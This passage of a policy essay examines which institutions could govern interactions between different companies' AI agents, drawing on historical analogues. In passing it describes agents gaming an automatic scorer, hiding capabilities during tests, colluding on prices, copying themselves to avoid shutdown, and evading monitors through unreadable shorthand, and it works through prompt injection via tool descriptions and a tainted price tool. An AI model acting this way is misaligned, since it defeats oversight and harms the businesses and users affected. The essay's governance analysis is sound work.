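With so few cases, some pattern is almost bound to appear by chance. If one case succeeded and two failed, a yes-or-no feature unrelated to success, with a 50% chance of being present in each case, would still separate the success from the two failures a quarter of the time. With eight such features, the number listed above the results in the table, the chance that at least one would do so is about 90%.

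These cases are also well known, so enough has been written about them to allow a comparison. Problems that nobody noticed, or that an ordinary agency quietly fixed, leave less of a record. Nobody can test whether Congress would have acted in the 1980s without Meyers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and reports that some of them raise the same difficulties.

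The cases are also different kinds of problem, and one of them combines several. Global Strategy Lab's *How Can Environmental Governance Help Us Tackle Antimicrobial Resistance?* divides resistance into overuse, unequal access to medicine, and a shortage of new drugs that everyone hopes someone else will fund. It looks for remedies in climate, water and biodiversity policy and finds that no single one fits everywhere. Carbon taxes offer a model for reducing overuse but little guidance on getting medicine to people who have none. Similarly, a reward that worked for orphan drugs may not help with an overloaded queue of AI agents.

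Two problems outside the original three provide a rough check. One quickly got an effective owner, while the other got a coordinating body within weeks but no overall owner.

The *Titanic* sank in April 1912 after hitting an iceberg, and more than 1,500 people died. In 1913 the Revenue Cutter Service, a forerunner of the Coast Guard, sent two ships to look for ice off Newfoundland and report its position, according to a U.S. Coast Guard history. A treaty made the patrol permanent the following year. Thirteen countries agreed to share the cost roughly in proportion to how much each benefited, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *International Ice Patrol*. More recently, each member's share has depended on its portion of the cargo that crosses the area during the ice season. The U.S. State Department bills the members.

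The results look excellent, although they come from the service that runs the patrol. The U.S. Coast Guard (2005) reported that in 92 years no ship had struck an iceberg outside the patrol's published limits. Members paid less than ten cents per gross ton, a measure of a ship's size.

The treaty came very quickly after the disaster, within two years, but about 80 years after ice sank the *Lady of the Lake* in 1833, with the loss of 70 people. Ice sank another 14 vessels between 1882 and 1890. The patrol was also unusually easy politically, because one patrol can serve every ship and captains already want to avoid icebergs. This case supports the lesson about committed money but not the one about licences, because the service that took on the work had suitable ships, not regulatory powers.

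The other problem is closer to AI. On 2 November 1988 a self-copying program spread across the Internet, then mainly a research network of about 60,000 computers, and reportedly infected up to 6,000 of them. Congress's audit office, the GAO, investigated and found in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) that universities and agencies looked after their own machines but nobody was responsible for the Internet as a whole.

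Within about two weeks, the Pentagon's research agency had set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) to coordinate the response to such attacks. CERT had a central staff of five and more than 100 specialists on call, but no authority to make anyone follow its advice. It expected to rely on the agency's money for perhaps three to five years, until it had proved its value and found other funding. GAO still wanted an official group to set security policy for the whole network. About eleven years later, after another virus, Brock (2000) made a similar case to a Senate subcommittee in *“ILOVEYOU” Computer Virus Highlights Need for Improved Alert and Coordination Capabilities*.

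CERT is evidence that a body without powers can do more than issue declarations, since it could offer practical help from the start. It also suggests that after a crisis, people set up an organization to help with the problem much faster than they make anyone responsible for it.

### How AI agents differ

Stewart estimates that Fleming warned of resistance at least 20 years before it became urgent. Institutions have much less time with AI. Developers replace their models within months, so a rule written for one generation of agents could take effect after most companies have moved on to the next. An essay from SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies peace and security, warns that the chance to ensure responsible use of interacting agents may soon pass.

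International agreements are particularly slow. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) point out in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that the Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Larger groups take longer. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in 8 months, but a later round among 125 countries took 91 months. Cihon and colleagues suggest building in regular renegotiation or expiry dates, so that an agreement can change with the technology. That would help with outdated rules, but it wouldn't make the first agreement any faster to reach.

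AI looks easier to coordinate than antibiotic use because only a few companies train the most capable models, whereas millions of doctors, farmers and patients use antibiotics. Those companies could afford a shared monitoring service, and they would notice if one of them refused to pay. In this respect AI resembles low Earth orbit, where SpaceX has enough satellites to gain from providing collision warnings itself. But almost any organisation can deploy AI, so an agreement among developers would not settle what a clinic and its supplier mean by "delivery date".

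A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also change it for every customer at once. This was not possible in the older cases, because nobody can update a resistant bacterium or a dead satellite. Such a change could spread a repair very quickly, though a bad change would spread just as fast.

The 1988 attack shows that getting software repaired depends on who controls it. The University of California, Berkeley, posted repairs within two days, but more than a month later several vendors reportedly still hadn't supplied theirs. One large vendor told GAO that it had to prepare about 12 versions of each repair for its different machines. Even when a repair was available, some sites didn't install it. AI models that anyone can download and run have the same weakness, because their developers can publish a safer version but can't make people use it.

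Stopping such models from spreading is also hard. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Governments could track uranium and missiles, but American export controls failed to contain encryption software. Vermeer therefore advises policymakers to be wary of any plan that relies on controlling the distribution of software or model files.

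Measurement is a bigger obstacle for AI than in the older cases. ESA can count objects in orbit, and health agencies can estimate deaths from resistant infections, but there is no agreed measure of the harm that arises from interactions between different companies' agents. Without one, a regulator couldn't set a use fee, and a funder couldn't tell whether its money had helped. Resistance once had a similar gap. The earliest study Stewart found of how common resistant bacteria were outside hospitals dates from 1957, fifteen years after researchers first saw resistant infections.

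Unlike drug-resistant bacteria, attackers learn from safety bulletins. In October 1988, when Berkeley sent out a repair for a different flaw, it also revealed where the flaw was. Over the next two months, intruders used it to enter computers at several sites, including the research organisation Mitre, which had repaired many of its machines but not the one the intruders found. A public register of failures between AI agents would carry the same risk, so its operator would need to warn the affected companies before publishing the details. Agents may exploit weaknesses too, as OpenAI's did when they looked for ways to fool an automatic scorer.

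### Earlier attempts to learn from such cases

Stewart studied antibiotic resistance to learn about AI, and concluded that resistance had been easier to deal with than AI because scientists could study it in a laboratory and largely agreed that it was dangerous. By contrast, 18% of the machine-learning experts in a 2022 survey thought that aligning AI with human intentions was not a real problem or not an important one.

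The first of those differences matters less for interacting agents than for the superhuman AI that Stewart had in mind. Researchers can already put agents together and watch them fight over a computer or fix prices. But they lack an equivalent of the 1957 study to measure how often such behavior occurs outside the laboratory.

Stewart draws other conclusions, such as that famous scientists can sometimes persuade governments to act, as Fleming did, but admits that it isn't clear how strongly the evidence supports them. The history of animal feed is probably more useful for AI. Britain had restricted penicillin with human patients in mind, and within a few years its newly discovered use in feed created a strong financial reason to relax the rules. Rules written for AI agents that shop could come under the same pressure when companies find a more profitable use for the agents.

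Blomquist and colleagues use economic theory to ask whether AI safety is a global public good. They match parts of it to the types of shared benefit that Hirshleifer described. Common standards for safety tests need contributions from many countries, basic monitoring is only as good as the weakest country's, and a breakthrough in proving that software is safe would be needed only once. This is more useful than giving all of AI safety one label, but it leaves out the overuse of common resources. For example, more safety research won't stop agents from flooding a shared queue.

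They also point out that some safety research makes AI more capable, so a government may not want to share it with a rival, a difficulty that orphan drugs don't have. Debris removal is the closest parallel among the three cases because it has potential military uses. Blomquist and colleagues suggest building on national rules before trying to write global ones, as countries did with aviation and nuclear safety. The FCC's influence over foreign satellite companies supports this approach, at least where one country has a market that others want to enter.

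*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that, as an alternative to both markets and governments, communities could jointly manage the things AI is made from, such as training data, model files and computing power. One existing example is the data cooperative, whose members control their pooled data much as the members of a credit union own their bank. This approach suits people who contribute to something together and expect to keep using it, but agents that meet once on the open web, acting for people who don't know each other, have no such community.

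Hatz argues, against a common objection, that a comparison can be useful even when AI differs a lot from the other case, because the comparison can supply concepts, warn about approaches that failed or make an ambitious proposal easier to discuss. For example, many writers have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Explaining why this would be hard draws attention to what inspectors could check, such as computer chips. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* cautions that the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons were the ones states would accept, not the most reliable ones available.

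Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* suggests making AI agents visible in much the same way as ships, whose tracking systems report their position, speed and owner. This would help the clinic's purchasing agent find out whom it was dealing with. But agents, unlike ships, could multiply or disappear before anyone had looked them up, so a tracking system would have to identify the person or organisation behind each one.

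## Who already handles parts of the AI problem?

Several organisations already work on how AI agents from different companies affect one another. They fund research, write protocols and test models. Each deployer or platform monitors and stops its own agents, but nobody monitors agents across companies or can stop them all in an emergency.

| Function | Who does it now | Source of money | What they can't do |
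|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Charities, Google and a British public funder | Short-term grants | Make anyone use the results |
| Standards | Industry groups, internet standards bodies and government agencies | Members' fees and public budgets | Make companies comply |
| Testing | Developers and government institutes | Company and public budgets | Test every combination of agents |
| Incident reporting | Developers and a non-profit database | Company budgets and donations | Record what nobody reports |
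| Monitoring | Each deployer or platform | Their own budgets | See agents elsewhere |
| Emergency response | Each deployer or platform | Their own budgets | Stop agents elsewhere |

### Paying for research

In June 2026, five organisations offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting agents. They were Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm Google.org, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. According to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), researchers can use the money to build simulated marketplaces and other test environments, study how groups of agents behave, look for weaknesses in identity and reputation protocols, or develop ways to monitor and control agents already in use.

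According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, applicants could request up to $300,000 for an exploratory study or up to $1 million for a more ambitious project. The total funding would cover ten projects at $1 million each or 33 exploratory studies at $300,000 each.

One selection criterion is whether a "market, coordination, or incentive failure" makes companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves. A faster way for agents to pay one another should score badly, because a company could sell it. A way to trace an error through several companies' agents should score better, because a company that paid for it would share the benefit with the others. The Orphan Drug Act began with a similar test, whether a drug would lose money, and the FDA found it impossible to apply. The funders have an easier task, because they are choosing a limited number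 of projects and don't owe money to everyone who qualifies.

Companies may take part in projects funded by Schmidt Sciences but can't lead them, and nobody may spend the grant money on lobbying. A team could therefore use its grant to design a way to halt agents on several platforms at once, but not to campaign for a law protecting the operators who used it. Schmidt Sciences also pays for large projects one year at a time and doesn't guarantee later payments.

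Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders expected to announce their decisions in autumn 2026. The projects last one or two years, so most results are unlikely before late 2027.

The sum is small for such a broad subject. *Expert Survey* (2025) rated areas of research on AI reliability and security by their importance and by how tractable they would be with $10 million over two years. Research on interactions between agents consistently ranked high. The joint call spreads about the same amount over four areas. In July 2025, the UK's AISI and its partners launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems aligned and under control, with £15 million, about twice as much as the joint call. Developers probably spend far more on the safety of their own models, but they don't publish comparable totals.

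ARIA's own programme, Scaling Trust, also starts from the idea that agents could make large numbers of secure contracts with one another without a middleman. For example, a contract could withhold the clinic's payment until a sensor at the clinic detected the refrigerator. This would help a buyer on the open web, where no marketplace can hold the money. But somebody would still have to write the right condition into the contract. If the contract released the money on the "delivery date", it would automatically pay out based on the original misunderstanding.

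### Common protocols and standards

Companies have a commercial reason to agree on how agents connect, and they have made more progress on this than on monitoring. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic gave it the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way to connect agents to outside tools. The Linux Foundation also hosts Agent2Agent, a protocol from Google that lets agents pass tasks to one another. Companies pay membership fees to support this work.

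These protocols specify how a message travels, but not what "delivery date" means or whether a tool is safe to use. Tool safety is a growing problem because agents now write many of the tools that other agents use. Reid and colleagues cite AISI research that found the share of tools available through MCP with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. An agent that needs to compare products might pick a tool from a public directory. If the tool favours one seller or copies the clinic's data, there may be no review board to remove it.

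Attackers can also hide instructions in a tool's description, which an agent may then follow. Reid and colleagues recommend that publishers sign their tools cryptographically, so that an agent can check where a tool came from before using it. A signature would expose a tampered copy, but it wouldn't help if the publisher was dishonest.

Internet standards bodies work on identity. The World Wide Web Consortium has published standards for digital identifiers and credentials that AI agents could use, and the Internet Engineering Task Force is developing Web Bot Auth, a way for automated visitors to identify themselves to websites. Both bodies rely on voluntary adoption, and fraudsters have good reason not to adopt the standards, even though honest companies may do so to win customers' trust.

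The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards, encourages open protocols and studies agent security and identity. NIST has public funding and technical staff, but companies don't have to follow its standards unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires it. The space agencies' debris committee was in much the same position until national regulators turned some of its advice into rules.

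### What governments do

AISI has a public budget and a mandate to test advanced models, but it isn't a regulator and can't order a company to withdraw a model. It belongs to an international network of similar institutes, launched in November 2024. Members compare methods and have tested agents together, but each has its own budget and answers to its own government.

More testing of agents in groups would help, but the results would go out of date quickly. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes a test in a marketplace with a handful of other agents. Six months later it may be competing with dozens of agents for the same few slots, and the others may have changed their strategies. Tests are also better at finding dangerous abilities than at ruling them out. One example is enough to show that an agent can deceive a trading partner, but an agent that behaves well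 in a test may have had a reason to hide what it can do.

Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what their agents can do and to keep people accountable for them. A clinic could use this advice to control its own purchasing agent, but the framework is voluntary and gives the clinic no power over a supplier's agent.

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide AI models and systems and on those that deploy them. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and the EU's AI Office can fine them if they don't. A developer can consider how its model behaves with other companies' agents, but its duty still concerns its own model. In the refrigerator case, the clinic, the supplier and the payment company could all have met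 their obligations without anyone having to examine how their three agents worked together.

In July 2023, leading AI companies voluntarily promised the White House that people inside and outside each company would test its systems before release. The promises carried no penalties of their own. An outside tester at OpenAI might have asked why the company's agents were exchanging messages, but a tester who traced an error to another company's agent would need that company's permission to investigate further.

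### Reporting what goes wrong

A non-profit runs the AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of harm from AI. Anyone can submit a case, but the non-profit has no power to demand a company's records. According to a presentation on NIST's website, most incidents of harm from AI go unreported.

Failures between companies are especially likely to be missing. The clinic might report spoiled vaccines to its insurer without knowing that an AI agent was involved, and the supplier would see only an order that it had filled on time.

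Reid and colleagues suggest that companies agree to share warning signs, so that when one notices a pattern, it can alert the others. This needs no new authority and could start with a few companies. But a company that stayed out might still hear the warnings, which is the same difficulty as with the ten companies and the monitoring service. Companies that joined would also face the embarrassment of giving rivals evidence of their own mistakes.

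### Whom do experts hold responsible?

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts in 37 countries who should deal with each of 24 risks, including those from interactions between agents. Their study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, see what the others said and can then change their answers. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated only risks they knew about, and 109 claimed expertise in multi-agent risks.

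Responsibility had three parts in this study: obligation (how far somebody should take the lead on a risk), capability (having the skills and resources to address it), and causal influence (contributing to the harm). The experts combined these into a single score from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

Developers of general-purpose models had a median score of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, grouped as one category, also had a median of 4 or 5 for most risks. Members of the public and others affected by AI usually scored 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. One expert wrote that the public lacks the power to reduce the risks, and that making it responsible would misplace the blame.

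Saeri and colleagues describe infrastructure providers' responsibility as comparatively low, though moderate to high for many risks. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which presents the study's results, defines infrastructure providers as organisations that provide computing power, cloud services or data for AI. The experts in the study also considered them the least vulnerable group, so they have less to lose than most if nobody acts.

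For interacting agents, the low score may understate what these companies could do. One expert argued that they carry much of the traffic between agents and tools, and could require agents to prove their identity before making sensitive requests. If the clinic and the supplier ran their agents on the same cloud service, its operator might be the only company able to switch off both. But a provider that had not caused the harm and had no duty to intervene would still get a low or middling score, even if it could act easily. The category also combines companies that supply data with those that supply computing power, and a data supplier can't switch off anyone's agent.

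Saeri and colleagues don't expect more data to settle this disagreement. Whether an infrastructure provider should answer for multi-agent risks depends partly on how much responsibility one assigns to distant causes of harm.

The experts also estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They put the chance for multi-agent risks at 5% or more, even if companies and governments took practical steps to reduce it. But they gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance, and multi-agent risks were not among the five they judged most severe. The estimates may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and studies have found that specialists often give extreme events higher odds than the best forecasters do.

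The ratings support giving developers and public bodies most of the responsibility, but they don't show which public body should handle interactions between agents. A standards body can define a shared vocabulary and a regulator can punish a company for ignoring it, yet the two share a single score in the survey. Saeri and colleagues also warn that developers and governments could fail together. A developer under pressure from competitors has a reason to lobby for weaker rules, which would leave neither the developer nor the government holding the other to account.

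### The jobs that nobody does

Reid and colleagues identify several jobs that no company or platform can do alone and no existing body has taken on. These gaps are widest in open environments, where agents have no common authority.

No issuer of credentials for AI agents is widely trusted, so an agent that cheats a clinic today can return tomorrow under another name. Technical standards for digital credentials already exist, and a credential could state, for example, which company is behind an agent. But a credential is only as trustworthy as the organisation that issued it. A commercial platform can vouch for its own agents but has no reason to vouch for anybody else's, and people who run agents on their own computers have no comparable issuer.

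Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, solved a similar problem for websites by giving out free certificates that browsers use to set up secure connections, and its service is now used almost everywhere. Reid and colleagues consider it the closest precedent, but agent identities would probably cost more to issue. Let's Encrypt only has to confirm that an applicant controls a web address, which a computer can do in seconds, while confirming that a real company stands behind an agent may require documents and a person to check them.

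The issuer would also need a way to cancel a credential after an agent misbehaved. Without a central service that everyone consults, the issuer can't reliably notify all those who might accept the credential that it has been cancelled. Current systems limit this problem by making credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to organise this, but none has taken it on.

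Reputation systems depend on first identifying who owns each agent. On Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of roughly 88 each. In a marketplace with the same pattern, a dishonest seller could have dozens of its own agents recommend one another, which is called a Sybil attack. If the marketplace could link each agent to its owner, it could count those recommendations as one.

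Even honest reviews can mislead, because language models that summarise them tend to give praise too much weight. A reliable system would therefore have to reward agents for reporting bad experiences and let outsiders audit its scores. Reid and colleagues found no system in use that met both requirements and resisted Sybil attacks. Project NANDA at MIT is building a registry that combines reputation scores from many operators. But the scores come from agents' reports about one another, and no operator is responsible for their accuracy.

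Nobody can call an emergency halt across platforms either. Suppose a popular tool that supplies market prices starts adding hidden instructions to its answers. Some agents follow them, and others pass them on in summaries to agents at other companies. Within hours, the instructions could reach dozens of organisations that have never dealt with one another. Removing the tool from its directory would stop it from reaching new agents but wouldn't recall the summaries already sent.

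Stock exchanges already suspend trading when prices fall too fast, software registries can withdraw faulty releases, and computer emergency teams coordinate the response to cyberattacks. Reid and colleagues point out that no standards body has brought the operators of agent platforms together to combine these methods. An operator that halted every connected agent might stop an attack, but it would also interrupt honest businesses, and the law is unclear on whether those businesses could recover their losses from the operator.

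A halt would be even harder if an agent learned to copy itself, obtain computing power and avoid shutdown. The company that first deployed it could limit the agent's spending and number of copies beforehand, but once copies were running on other people's computers, nobody would have the authority to stop them all.

The remaining gap is in monitoring whole populations of agents. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which groups of language models developed shared conventions and strong biases as a group. Watching one agent at a time could miss this. One proposal is to map which agents influence which others and look for groups that are gaining unusual power or abilities. A marketplace could do this because its members' agents deal with one another through its platform, but nobody can observe all the interactions between agents on the open web. Companies could pool their observations, though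 the methods are at an early stage and there is no agreed institution to run them.

Agents might also develop a shorthand that is efficient for them but unreadable to people. A monitor could require them to explain each message in plain language, but the explanation might not match what the agents were doing. Access to the messages also doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand them in time. OpenAI could read its own agents' messages and was still slow to connect them with the attack on Hugging Face.

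## Which institution could take the lead?

No existing body passes all four tests of ownership for interactions between AI agents: an explicit mandate, a lasting budget, the power to act and a duty to account for results. A non-profit could lead on issuing identities for agents, and a public AI institute could lead on coordinating the response when something goes wrong. But only governments can order an unwilling company to stop its agents, and no government has authority over every company whose agents might interact.

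A lead body would also need the technical skill to understand what agents are doing, enough independence to criticise developers, and international reach. The table compares six kinds of candidate.

| Candidate | Mandate | Budget | Power | Answers to | Technical skill | Independence from developers | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body | From its members | Lasts while members pay | Only what members accept | Its members | High | Low | Wherever members operate |
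| National AI institute or standards agency | To test models or write standards | Public, but easy to cut | Little | Its government | High | Fairly high | Mostly national |
| Sector regulator | For its own sector | Usually secure | Strong | Lawmakers and courts | Varies | Fairly high | National, plus foreign firms that want access |
| Technical non-profit | Chosen by its founders | Raised every year | Can refuse its own service | Its board | High | Depends on donors | Global |
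| International body | Needs agreement among states | States' contributions | Usually weak | Member states | Would have to hire | Fairly high | Potentially global |
| Research funder | Chosen by its donors | Lasts until grants end | Over grant recipients | Its donors or government | Through its researchers | Depends on donors | Global |

### Starting without a new law

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. They could act faster than any government could. If one of them discovered a message that made agents give away customers' data, it could warn the others the same day, and each could change its own models.

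But the members pay for the Forum, so it is unlikely to impose a rule that costs them much. All six are American, so its rules would not bind a business that runs its agents on a Chinese model anyone can download. The Forum would be especially ill-suited to dealing with collusion between pricing agents, because competition authorities would be suspicious of rivals who met to discuss how their agents set prices.

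A research funder whose money came from elsewhere would be more independent, and it could start before anyone agreed on a permanent owner. The Cooperative AI Foundation has already brought 40 experts together, at a 2026 workshop it held with the Brookings Institution, a think tank. The resulting memo, announced in the foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, sets out five tasks: identifying agents, testing them together, monitoring them, reporting incidents and rewarding responsible behaviour. The foundation then advertised a seminar on who was best placed to do each task.

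A funder could pay for a prototype, run it for two or three years and hand it to a permanent body. The danger is that no permanent body will want it. By then, companies would depend on a service whose grant was about to end, and the funder would have to either close it or become its owner. The funder should therefore name a successor at the start and get its agreement.

### How a non-profit helped encrypt the web

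A technical non-profit could run a shared service for longer than a research grant lasts, as Let's Encrypt does. Reid and colleagues consider Let's Encrypt the closest precedent for an issuer of agent identities.

A browser uses a website's certificate, a digital file, to check that it has reached the right site and to encrypt the connection. Before 2015, certificates often cost money and took complicated manual work to install. Let's Encrypt's *Ten Years as a Free, Open, and Automated Certificate Authority* (2025) describes how a small group began planning an issuer of free certificates in 2013 and set up a non-profit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), to run it. The first sponsors were Mozilla (which makes the Firefox browser), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), the technology companies Cisco and Akamai, the University of Michigan, and IdenTrust (an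 existing certificate issuer).

Browsers accept certificates only from issuers they trust, and they don't yet trust a new one. IdenTrust, which browsers already trusted, used its own certificate to vouch for Let's Encrypt's, so most browsers accepted them from the start in September 2015. According to ISRG (2025), Let's Encrypt could not have launched without IdenTrust's help. A new issuer of agent identities would probably need a similar backer.

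Let's Encrypt then made its certificates easy to adopt. It published an open standard that let anyone write software to request them automatically. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Encrypt*, report that web server software and large hosting platforms built this in. Many website owners could therefore get a certificate without thinking about it. Browser makers also pressured site owners to use encryption, and in 2018 Google's Chrome began to label unencrypted sites "not secure".

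The share of encrypted page loads in Firefox rose from below 30% to around 80% in about five years. In *A Note from our Executive Director*, Let's Encrypt's director, Aas (2025), puts the starting point at 39% and says the organisation can't claim all the credit.

The service cost about $4.5 million in 2025, or less than one cent for each of the more than 500 million websites it supported. Funding comes from companies, individual donors and grants. ISRG worries that success could threaten this funding, because people may take a service for granted if they never notice it.

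Let's Encrypt keeps its costs down partly by not confirming which organisation runs a website. An issuer of agent identities would have to confirm who runs each agent. Suppose an employee paid $40 an hour needed 15 minutes to check each company. Each check would cost $10, and checking a million companies would cost $10 million, more than twice Let's Encrypt's yearly budget.

Cancelling identities would add to the cost. In early 2025 Let's Encrypt was answering 84 billion automatic queries a week about whether certificates were still valid. It planned to end this service that year and publish lists of cancelled certificates instead, because answering the queries was expensive and bad for users' privacy. A list may be good enough for websites, but an agent about to make a payment might need an immediate answer.

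A non-profit also depends on others to require its certificates. Browser makers could warn visitors away from a site without one, but no company mediates between agents on the open web in a comparable way. Large marketplaces and cloud providers could refuse agents without a recognised identity, though each could do so only for its own customers. A non-profit is therefore a strong candidate to issue identities, but a much weaker one to punish agents that misbehave.

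### Coordinating without giving orders

A company might more readily report a failure to a national AI institute or standards agency, such as Britain's AISI or America's NIST, than to a competitor. But these bodies have little power over developers, and a new government could cut their budgets or change their priorities. The case for giving them a larger role depends on how much they can achieve without the power to give orders. The best evidence on that comes from computer emergency response teams.

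The Pentagon's research agency set up the first of these teams, CERT, after the 1988 attack on the Internet. FIRST, an international association of response teams, says the people fighting the attack had worked separately, duplicating effort and producing conflicting solutions. The agency placed CERT at a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015).

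Other teams soon followed CERT. The US Department of Energy formed one for its own laboratories. The Defense Communications Agency created another for Milnet, a military network, because its users still had no central source of security fixes, according to the National Academies' *Appendix C Emergency Response Teams*. Over the next two years more teams appeared, each with its own funding, users and reporting rules. Differences in language, time zone and technical conventions made it hard for them to work together. After another major incident in October 1989, the teams founded FIRST to share warnings while continuing to serve their own users.

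An AI institute could host a similar team for failures between agents. If the clinic and several other buyers reported late deliveries, the team might notice that all the orders had used the same field. It could then warn the suppliers and suggest a clearer definition of the field. The team wouldn't need to force anyone to cooperate, because buyers and suppliers both want goods to arrive on time.

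This would work much less well for collusion, because the shops that profit from it don't want help.

### Regulators and the flash crash

Sector regulators can act even when a company doesn't want their help. A financial regulator, for example, can fine a bank or restrict its business, whether a person or an AI agent broke the rules. It also knows the sector well and usually has a secure budget. Financial regulators have already tested this approach on a failure among automated traders with different owners.

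American share prices were already down about 4% on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, investigated this "flash crash" with the regulator of futures markets, where people trade contracts to buy or sell something at a later date.

The regulators found that an investment firm had used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures tied to share prices. The program sold in proportion to how much others were trading, regardless of price. As prices fell, high-speed traders rapidly traded contracts among themselves, which raised the trading volume and made the program sell faster. American prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the same market, and experts still disagree about how much each factor contributed. But the feedback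 between the program and the high-speed traders clearly illustrates what Hammond and colleagues call destabilising dynamics, one of their seven risk factors for AI agents.

An automatic safeguard on the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices there steadied and began to recover. But the pause didn't cover the stock exchanges, where some shares kept falling and briefly traded for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

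Five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a rule for all US stock exchanges. If the price of a large company's shares moved 10% within five minutes, every exchange had to pause trading in them for five minutes. The SEC could act this quickly because it already supervised all the exchanges. A rule that covered only some exchanges would have sent traders to the others.

Trading pauses can also cause problems. A later version of the system triggered more than 1,200 of them on 24 August 2015. Many were in funds, which traders struggled to price when they couldn't trade some of the shares the funds held.

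Relying on sector regulators is difficult mainly because agents move between sectors. When the clinic bought its refrigerator, a health regulator might have looked at how the clinic stored vaccines, a payments regulator at when the money moved, and a consumer authority at the supplier's order form. None of them would have had reason to examine how the three agents worked together. Even the 2010 crash involved two regulators, although futures and shares were closely connected. No regulator oversees agents in general the way the SEC oversees the stock market.

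### International bodies

An international body could in principle set rules for American, Chinese and European agents, and would give countries without large AI companies a say. The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. Both could help countries agree on what the risks are, but neither can give orders.

A body with stronger powers would be harder to join. Cihon and colleagues describe a choice between a broad agreement with weak rules and a narrow one with strict rules. Negotiators gave the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change few legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left.

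A smaller group of states could start with stricter rules, and the European Union is the nearest existing example. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) argues that Europe should build the infrastructure and rules for others to follow. The EU has some of the necessary power. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand that a developer reduce a serious risk, restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the market. The office can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These rules apply to foreign developers that offer models in the EU, so they have some of the cross-border reach that the US radio regulator has over satellites.

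The AI Office is less suited to emergencies. The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with developers and use its formal powers if those aren't enough. During these talks, a developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes legally binding, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* This works for a disagreement about testing, but a failure between agents could spread to dozens of companies before the first meeting. The AI Office also shares enforcement of the law with other bodies, and its own part is general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

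### Who could stop agents on several platforms?

The earlier example of a price tool that spreads hidden instructions shows what an emergency halt across platforms would require. Suppose 30 platforms in eight countries let their agents use the tool, and an attacker uses it to instruct agents to pay deposits into a new bank account.

The first platform to notice a problem sees a few strange payments and can't tell whether the fault is its own. A response team at a national AI institute could connect that platform's report with one from another platform. The team would need reports within minutes or hours, in a common format. It would also have to know that the reports came from real platforms, or a dishonest competitor could disable the tool by reporting a fake attack. A non-profit issuer could verify the platforms' identities in advance.

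Somebody then has to decide what to stop. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes how a company can already pause one queue of transactions, set spending limits that stop its agents automatically, or undo recent changes to its files. The response team could start by asking all 30 platforms to block the tool and hold any payments based on its answers. This would interrupt far less business than stopping every agent.

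Even that request might take too long if each platform had to consult its lawyers. The platforms could instead agree on a trigger beforehand, as stock exchanges do. For example, if three of them confirmed the same hidden instruction within an hour, all 30 would block the tool for two hours. An industry body could negotiate this agreement, provided it included the platforms as well as the developers. A public authority should decide on any longer or wider block, because it would affect businesses that never signed the agreement.

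The platforms would also want protection from lawsuits. They could promise not to sue one another over a halt made in good faith, but their contract couldn't stop an outside business from suing. Stock exchanges have stronger protection. In 2005 an American appeals court ruled that investors couldn't sue the Nasdaq exchange for damages over trades it had cancelled, because it had acted as a regulator under the SEC's supervision. AI platforms have no such status, so lawmakers would have to create the protection.

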